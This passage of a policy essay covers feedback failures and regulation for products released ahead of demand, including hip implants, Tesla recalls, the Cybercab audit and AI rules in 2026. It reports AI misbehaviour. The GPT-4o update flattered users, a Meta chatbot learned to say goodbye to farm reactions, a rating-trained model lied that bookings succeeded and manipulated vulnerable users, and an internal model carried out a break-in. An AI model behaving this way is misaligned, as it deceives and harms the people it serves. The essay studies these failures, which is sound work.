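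Carmakers seem to have responded. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reports that lane systems were on in 87 percent of nearly 2,400 vehicles serviced around Washington, DC, and credits carmakers with largely solving the problem of annoying alerts. This is a good example of silent feedback improving a product, although it took years and required outside researchers to count how many systems were switched on.

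However, part of the increase may be due to the spread of settings menus. eDriving's *Drivers are aware of benefits of crash avoidance systems* reports that systems controlled through a menu were more likely to be on than those with a button. Only one model in the earlier study used a menu, compared with just over half of the vehicles in the later one. Some drivers may have kept the lane system on because they couldn't find the setting rather than because they liked it.

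*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025) counted only systems that keep the driver's last setting, because a system that turns itself on whenever the car starts would be on at the dealership even if its owner switched it off on every trip.

By contrast, Hines (2026), in *New IAG study*, reports an Australian insurer's finding that 60 percent of drivers disable safety systems. The two results may not conflict, because a driver who sometimes turns off one of several systems could count as disabling them but still have the lane system on when a researcher checks. The IIHS observations are better evidence of how often a particular system is on.

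### How defaults inflate usage counts

Turning a feature on by default causes the same problem for software companies as hidden settings do for carmakers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten million people have a program with an optional AI agent, and 200,000 of them turn it on and use it each month. The company then turns it on for everybody, and 30 percent of the other 9.8 million start it by accident or out of curiosity. The company counts anyone who starts the agent at least once in a month as an active user.

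The supplier can now report 3.14 million active users, nearly 16 times as many as before, although the number of people who want the agent has not grown. Something similar happened within days of OpenAI starting to choose thinking models for its users.

An inflated count can also make a product look safer. Suppose the original users send five error reports a month for every 1,000 people, and the new ones send 0.1:

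| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | 200,000 | 3,140,000 |
| Error reports per month | 1,000 | 1,294 |
| Reports per 1,000 users | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The reporting rate has fallen by more than 90 percent, but the agent is as faulty as before. A manager who watches that rate may conclude that the release went well, and so cut back on testing.

A supplier can avoid this mistake by counting users who chose to turn on the agent separately from those who had it on by default, and by recording how often each group keeps the agent's changes.

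### Hip implants and independent registries

Some failures are discovered only when someone outside the company counts them. In 2003 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling the ASR, an artificial hip joint with a metal ball that moved in a metal cup. Surgeons implanted it in about 93,000 people worldwide. In many patients, the ball and cup wore against each other and released metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, and surgeons had to replace the joint.

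Patients noticed pain, but they could not tell whether the implant's design had caused it. A surgeon who saw three failures might blame bad luck or the angle of the cup. DePuy received complaints, but it could explain them the same way, and complaints alone do not give a failure rate.

A joint registry records almost every joint replacement in a country, including the patient and the exact implant. If the implant later has to be replaced, the registry records that too, so researchers can calculate the replacement rate for each model. They do not need the patient to identify the fault or the maker to admit it.

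Australia's registry identified an unusually high replacement rate for DePuy's ASR hip implant in 2007. DePuy withdrew the implant there in late 2009, citing falling sales, and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then, the registry for England and Wales had found that about 12 to 13 percent of patients needed another operation within five years, several times the rate for conventional hip implants. The United States had no comparable national registry while the ASR was on sale.

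Registries detect only the failures that lead to another operation, and they need enough of those to distinguish a bad implant from chance. The Australian warning came about four years after the ASR went on sale. The implant wasn't withdrawn worldwide for another three years, because the registry could not make DePuy act.

The ASR hip implant is at best a weak example of technology push. People with worn-out hips had an obvious need, and DePuy designed one version of the ASR to compete with a metal implant that surgeons were already using successfully. Patients had not asked for this design, but they rarely ask for a specific one. The case shows that a company can miss a serious fault even in an established market where expert buyers see the results.

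AI agents have no equivalent of a joint registry. Such a registry could record how many tasks each version of an agent performed and how many of its actions people later had to reverse. This would be practical for payments and bookings, which already leave records, but harder for errors such as a wrong figure in a report. The registry would also have to protect users' privacy, which would be difficult if it collected the documents themselves.

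### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Developers can misread user feedback even when they receive millions of reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them, so the model probably learned to agree more.

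OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automatic tests generally gave good results, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' ratings over the experts' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

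By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Supporters of early release can fairly point out that real use exposed a fault testing had missed, and that OpenAI corrected it within a week of the release. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them were asking for advice about their health or relationships. A trial with a few thousand volunteers and a test for flattery could probably have exposed the same fault.

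Feedback failed at two of the five steps, noticing and interpreting. Flattery does not feel like an error to the person receiving it, so some users reported a failure as a success. Most users had also chosen to use ChatGPT, which shows that seeking out a product is not enough to make someone a good judge of it. Someone asking whether to quit a job, unlike an accountant checking a total, has no correct answer to compare with the model's.

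OpenAI promised to give more weight to its expert testers and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. It also planned an "alpha" stage in which volunteers could give direct feedback before launch. These volunteers would be closer to lead users than the people in its earlier trial, whose reactions it judged mainly from ratings and patterns of use.

### Training models on users' reactions

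Experiments at Meta have reproduced the problem under controlled conditions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart, or "Love", reaction. Only about 0.1 percent did. They then used the predictions to train two versions of the chatbot, one with three times as much weight on the reactions as the other, and tried both on real users:

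| Weight on "Love" reactions | Change in reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly while the user was still talking. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The predictions sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely love being turned down, so the researchers relied on a separate safety score to counter this.

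Meta's later paper on chatbots that play characters, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), came to a more cautious conclusion. Meta publicly released eight of the 15 model versions described in the paper, and seven of them increased how much people used the chatbots. People used the other, version 12, less, even though it did especially well on the model that predicted people's preferences, winning about 70 percent of comparisons.

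Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up when a chatbot asked a useful clarifying question, and gave one instead for the final answer or a friendly goodbye. They judged these reactions unsuitable for training a model directly and used them only to help choose training examples. Their main goal was to keep people talking, so their successes are not evidence that the chatbots became safer.

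Written feedback is often more informative than users' reactions, but it is also hard to collect. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from real conversations with chatbots. About 82 percent contained no explicit feedback, and 17 percent contained complaints or corrections, which leaves only about 1 percent for praise. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used a broader definition that included rephrasing a request, and found feedback in more than half of the later messages in long conversations.

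Praise can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some people praised a chatbot for answering questions it should have refused. The researchers also used complaints to write better answers. A model trained on those answers improved on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such disappointing results come partly from how researchers measure success. They had models revise answers that real users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for a stronger model and from 26 to 53 percent for a weaker one.

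Another AI model then judged which revision was better. When only the revision based on criticism had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34 percent of the time for the stronger model and 54 percent for the weaker one. A developer that relies on AI to sort millions of comments could therefore throw away the most useful ones.

The researchers also used AI to decide whether a revision had fixed the problem, and in the real conversations people agreed with its judgments only slightly more often than chance would predict. Agreement was much better in a second experiment, where the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers. Criticism helped in that experiment too, raising the weaker model's success rate from 43 to 78 percent.

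A more serious danger for agents is that training on users' ratings may teach them to hide their failures. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model to get good ratings from simulated users who wanted to book tickets. The booking tool always failed, but the users could not see this and gave low ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

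In another test, the model gave advice to people with personal problems. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise those users and give them that encouragement, while behaving well with everyone else. Filtering out the bad conversations with another AI helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

These users were AI models, and the researchers designed the situations to tempt the model. The results therefore show what effects such training can have, but not how often they occur in real products. A developer can guard against the booking failure by checking the airline's records instead of asking the traveller, who may not discover the lie until she reaches the airport.

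## Effects on what regulators can do

If a developer misses a fault in a product, or learns of it and keeps selling, the public has to rely on a regulator. The regulator needs evidence that the product is harmful and the power to change it, but regulators rarely have both at once.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that a government can easily change a technology while it is young, but that nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

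A technology becomes harder to control as companies invest in it and people arrange their lives around it, because both then resist changes. But regulators have managed many risks better than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*. When a new machine causes a familiar kind of harm, such as pollution from an engine's exhaust, regulators can predict the harm before the machine is widely used. They have also kept flying and nuclear power fairly safe without predicting every accident, because a small number of skilled organisations run the equipment and can build in several layers of protection.

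According to the article, more trouble is likely when the harm depends on how people use a technology, or when one name covers many different things, as "artificial intelligence" does. By this standard, driver assistance is much easier to assess in advance than an agent that can do anything in a browser, because engineers have long known that people pay less attention when a machine does the work.

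Building ahead of demand can give a regulator more time. While few people use a product, changing it is cheap, although few users also produce little evidence. Turning the product on by default ends that period early. Suppose a product starts with $U_0$ users, the number doubles every $d$ months, and the regulator needs $T$ months to investigate. When it finally acts, the number of users is

$$U = U_0 \times 2^{T/d}$$

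NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, and a recall followed about 28 months later. Paid Copilot seats doubled in six months of 2026. At that rate, a product would have about 25 times as many users after 28 months. A supplier with a large customer base can achieve the same growth overnight by changing a default setting.

Software has also made it easier than it was in 1980 to control a technology that is already in use. Collingridge advised governments to favour technologies that people could correct cheaply and to avoid depending on any single technology. An over-the-air update can cheaply correct a car that is already on the road. The regulator still needs the legal power to demand the update, and evidence that it works.

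### Who has to prove what

Four kinds of rules apply to most products. They differ mainly in who has to produce the evidence, and when:

| Kind of rule | Who must prove what | When |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | The maker must satisfy an authority that the design meets the rules | Before the first sale |
| Self-certification with recall | The maker declares that the product complies; to force a recall, the regulator must show that it doesn't, or that it has a dangerous defect | Mostly after sale |
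| Liability | An injured person must show that the product or the maker's conduct was at fault and helped to cause the injury | After an injury |
| Consumer law | A regulator or customer must show that the company misled people or treated them unfairly | Usually after people have bought the product or signed up |

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Type approval keeps such a product off the market, while the other three kinds of rule allow it to be sold until somebody finds enough evidence against it. A product released ahead of demand has little record of use, so whether it can be sold depends heavily on which kind of rule applies.

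Type approval also has drawbacks. It delays good products as well as bad ones, and an authority can test only for the hazards its rules cover.

Under American law, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA's standards. The agency does not approve vehicles before production, but it can order recalls of those that break its standards (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

Consumer law works well for products that people never asked for, because a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. The Australian case over Copilot and the American order against General Motors both concerned what companies had told their customers. Private claims can be harder to win. Tesla buyers who say the company misled them about self-driving want to sue as a group. Tesla argues that there is no proof that all of them saw the statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify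 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The drivers have since asked the full appeals court to let the group claims proceed, according to *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

### A robotaxi without a brake pedal

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met all the federal standards that applied to it. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day. According to the notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 cars and examines how far Tesla relied on its decision that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

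One of those standards requires the brakes to be worked by a foot control. On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which it had to answer under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover the brakes, the mirrors and the indicators, which under the standards should cancel when the steering wheel turns back. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It replied but marked the whole answer confidential, so outsiders cannot judge its reasoning.

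According to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026), carmakers normally certify their own cars, as Tesla did, and the dispute is over whether they can do so for a car that lacks controls the standards describe. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, also tried to self-certify in 2022. After about two years of dispute with NHTSA, it agreed to apply for an exemption, which it received in July 2026. The exemption limits Zoox to 2,500 vehicles a year, whereas Tesla hopes to build Cybercabs by the million, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

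Tesla may also be counting on the rules to change before NHTSA finishes. NHTSA is working on eight changes to its standards, including those for brake pedals and mirrors, and says it wants to remove unnecessary barriers to automated vehicles. It insists that the existing standards apply until it changes them. If NHTSA drops the pedal requirement first, Tesla will have a head start over Zoox, which asked for permission.

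The audit is a fairly good example of a regulator acting early. NHTSA began it when about 1,000 cars were involved, and waiting would have made the problem harder to fix because a software update can't add a brake pedal. But the disputed standards cover equipment, so a car could meet them all and still drive badly. Evidence about how it drives may have to come from outsiders. For example, the person who petitioned NHTSA about Tesla's robotaxis in school zones supplied three links to video footage.

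### Repairing two million cars by software

In December 2023 Tesla recalled nearly every car with Autopilot that it had sold in the United States. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers appeared to have misused Autopilot in ways that Tesla could have foreseen. Tesla said in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and it sent out an update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver's attention.

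By January 2026 Tesla had used the update to fix 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a visit to a garage usually reach a far smaller share of cars.

It is less clear whether the update worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry after learning of 20 crashes in updated cars. Its notice, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), says that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA had also run tests with the driver-monitoring camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The 20 crashes do not show that the fix failed, since some drivers will crash whatever the warnings. But the test result suggests that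 the update did not improve that part of the system. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

Other software fixes have had mixed results. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an inquiry into a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars remotely. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that Tesla had updated the software to better detect obstacles and blocked cameras, and that the incidents had been rare and minor. But in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine Waymo's fix for cars that passed stopped school buses. CBT News reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished updating its 2,895 vehicles.

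Updates therefore speed up what used to be the slow part of a recall, reaching the product. The regulator still has to check the result, and if a maker changes its software every few weeks, the regulator has a new version to check each time.

### A verdict six years after the crash

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

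In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

The case shows how much a claimant may depend on the company's records. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. The judge later sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The jury also saw internal evidence and compared Tesla's marketing with what the system did, which outsiders can rarely do.

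Tesla has appealed, with support from Florida, Alabama and Georgia, which argue that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society. The states want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. That limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, joined other groups in a brief objecting that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The court lists the appeal as pending.

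If the verdict stands, other carmakers will have a strong reason to guard against inattentive drivers. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had replaced the car's software many times by then. Liability also works poorly for small losses, because few people would hire a lawyer over a spreadsheet that an AI agent had ruined.

### Approval before sale in Europe and China

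European carmakers need approval from a national authority before selling a new model, and an approval in one member state normally applies throughout the European Union. A maker whose technology does not fit the existing rules can apply for an exemption, but must show that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. The authority can then give provisional approval for its own country while the European Commission decides. Makers must also check whether a software update affects something the authority has approved, and seek a new decision if it does.

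This slows releases. Three years after Tesla opened Full Self-Driving to all its North American buyers, drivers in the European Union were still waiting. They avoided the risks that NHTSA is now investigating, but they also went without any protection the system may have offered against crashes. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can calculate a reliable crash rate, so outsiders can't tell whether Europeans gained or lost by waiting.

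China also requires government approval before a car model can be sold, and in 2025 it extended its control to updates. In March 2025, three students died in a Xiaomi car that had been driving with assistance shortly before it crashed. The industry ministry then told carmakers to stop testing unfinished driving features on customers, to get approval for certain updates, and to avoid terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements. In December it approved the first two models that could drive themselves without constant supervision, but it in effect set their operational design domain itself by limiting their speed and restricting them to particular roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

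China's ban on customer testing rules out giving test software to selected owners, as Tesla did in 2020. But the Xiaomi car had been through China's approval process, so approval before sale is weak protection against a hazard that the tests don't cover.

### Customers as defenders

For some companies, changing the law is a large part of the business plan. American law professors Jordan Barry and Elizabeth Pollman call this "regulatory entrepreneurship". On the Oxford Law Blogs (2017), they describe three tactics: operating in legal grey areas or breaking the law, growing "too big to ban" before regulators can respond, and mobilising users as a political force.

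Uber used its customers to fight regulation in New York in 2015, when the mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit its growth. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes how Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed a 25-minute wait for a car and led users to a petition. Uber also offered free rides to a protest. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan, but in 2018 the city froze most new licences for ride-hailing cars.

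Barry and Pollman's theory implies that a product few people want should be easier to regulate, because people would not lobby officials to protect, for example, an AI button they had been trying to remove. Microsoft withdrew Recall from its 2024 launch without a regulator's order, because most people who spoke up opposed it. If this effect is strong, a company that pushes an unpopular agent gives regulators time to act before the agent has users who would defend it.

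The effect is probably weaker for bundled products, because an order against the agent could also take away the program customers do want. GitHub's customers, for example, might oppose an order against its coding agent to avoid losing the chat, even if they never wanted the agent.

Low user demand removes one obstacle to regulation, but often not the largest, because companies also have defenders who are not customers. Three states and a business lobby supported Tesla in the Benavides appeal because they cared about punitive damages and product liability. Governments may also support an industry for economic reasons. NHTSA, for example, speaks of keeping America's lead in automated vehicles.

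### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

Regulators can also require changes before the public wants them. In the early 1970s NHTSA wanted carmakers to fit airbags or other devices that protect people automatically. When these were delayed, it required all 1974 models to have an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

The interlock raised belt use at first. Observers at 138 sites found that 59 percent of drivers in 1974 models wore belts, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. In NHTSA's study of 19 cities, the figures were 67 and 28 percent, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). But belt use fell over time as drivers disconnected the device or found ways around it.

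Motorists sent members of Congress so many angry letters about the interlock that the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, as Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported. In October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed a law abolishing it. In his statement (Ford Library, 1974), he praised the interlock's aim but called it "intensely unpopular with the American motorist".

Congress also barred NHTSA from requiring a continuous buzzer. The agency replaced it with a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds, which had almost no effect. In a test with rental cars, 13.1 percent of drivers with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those without a reminder. Congress did not lift this limit until 2012.

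NHTSA introduced the interlock without extensive trials, even though the one earlier study it had paid for found that about a third of drivers would disconnect such a system in their own cars. The study also found that belt use with the interlock (56 percent) was not significantly higher than with a reminder alone (about 50 percent). But the study used rental cars, which drivers are less likely to tamper with, and another study found that the reminder buzzer made no difference in private cars. NHTSA therefore had a reason to try something stronger, but it would have learned more by testing the interlock with a few thousand volunteers than by putting it in a whole year's production of cars.

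The case supports both sides of the argument about defenders. The interlock saved lives, but few people defended it, so Congress could abolish it quickly. Yet the public directed its anger at the regulator, which lost a power it might have used more gently as a result of that anger. The same law made recalls free for owners, which shows that Congress was willing to strengthen NHTSA where motorists could see the benefit.

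### AI rules in 2026

The United States still has no general approval system for AI models, but in 2026 its government began to influence releases. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create any licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

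If so, it lacks the published criteria that are an important part of type approval. A carmaker seeking approval in Europe can read the rules and know what it has to prove. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a delay reflects a danger, a political dispute or caution. Export controls are also a poor substitute for a safety law, because they are meant to govern what reaches other countries and foreign nationals.

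In thirty days, a tester can run a week-long agent task only four times in a row, so the government may need to start testing earlier as agents take on longer work.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The filing came about four months after the incident, much faster than the Benavides case reached a jury, but the state still has to prove its claims. A state can also afford a lawsuit that a small company with a damaged server could not.

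The European Union chose to write its rules in advance. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages, some of which lawmakers have since postponed:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
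| December 2027 | Most rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, postponed from August 2026 |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, postponed from August 2027 |

The Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. That is a fair reason, since companies cannot easily comply without them. But the delay also means that agents can spread through offices for more than another year before most of the high-risk rules apply.

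The Act's requirements for a system also depend heavily on its intended purpose. An agent sold for screening job applicants is generally high-risk, while a general office agent may not be. If an employer then uses the office agent to screen applicants, the employer can take on the legal duties of a provider. This makes sense when the employer deliberately chose the new use, but it is less fair when the supplier switched on an agent with no clear purpose and left its customers to find one.

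### Withdrawing a model

The Commerce Department could remove Anthropic's models quickly because Anthropic hosts them and can cut off everyone's access. Hosting, like over-the-air updates for cars, lets a company change a product that people are already using, which makes late control much easier than Collingridge expected.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over its copies. A regulator can order websites to stop offering the files and forbid companies to use them, but it cannot find every copy, and people can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. A published model is easy to control only until its release, so a rule that relies on recalling it comes too late.

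Published weights do help with the other half of the dilemma, because independent researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission and may discover its harms sooner. Customers also depend less on a single supplier, which fits Collingridge's advice to keep options open. When Anthropic had to withdraw its models, a business that relied on them had no copy to fall back on. These are good reasons to publish a model if its worst uses would do limited harm, but weak reasons if it can break into well-defended systems.

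Withdrawing a hosted model also becomes harder in practice as people come to depend on it. A government can switch off a little-used agent with few complaints, but if hospitals and banks have built their work around one, switching it off may itself be dangerous, and they will have serious objections.

### Models that stay inside a company

Many of these rules take effect only when a product reaches the public. The 30-day period in the American framework is counted back from the release date. Europe's duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before then. Recalls and most consumer law apply only to products that somebody has bought or used. A developer can therefore avoid many of these rules by letting only its own staff use a model.

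Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but not from the model's own actions, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, or from someone stealing the weights. Rules that take effect when a model is released may even encourage a company to use a risky model internally for longer, where no outside tester sees it.

This is the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma in an extreme form. A single company can still change or delete the model, but outsiders know almost nothing about it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar stage in the 1970s, when scientists paused early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had assessed the danger. It credits that control largely to public funding, which comes with conditions, and to a small community of researchers who could debate the risks among themselves. AI companies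 are also few, but they fund their own research and compete with one another.

A legislature can instead impose duties on anyone who builds or uses a powerful model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state still relies mostly on what the companies choose to examine, so the law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, since they may be the only people who have seen the model in use.
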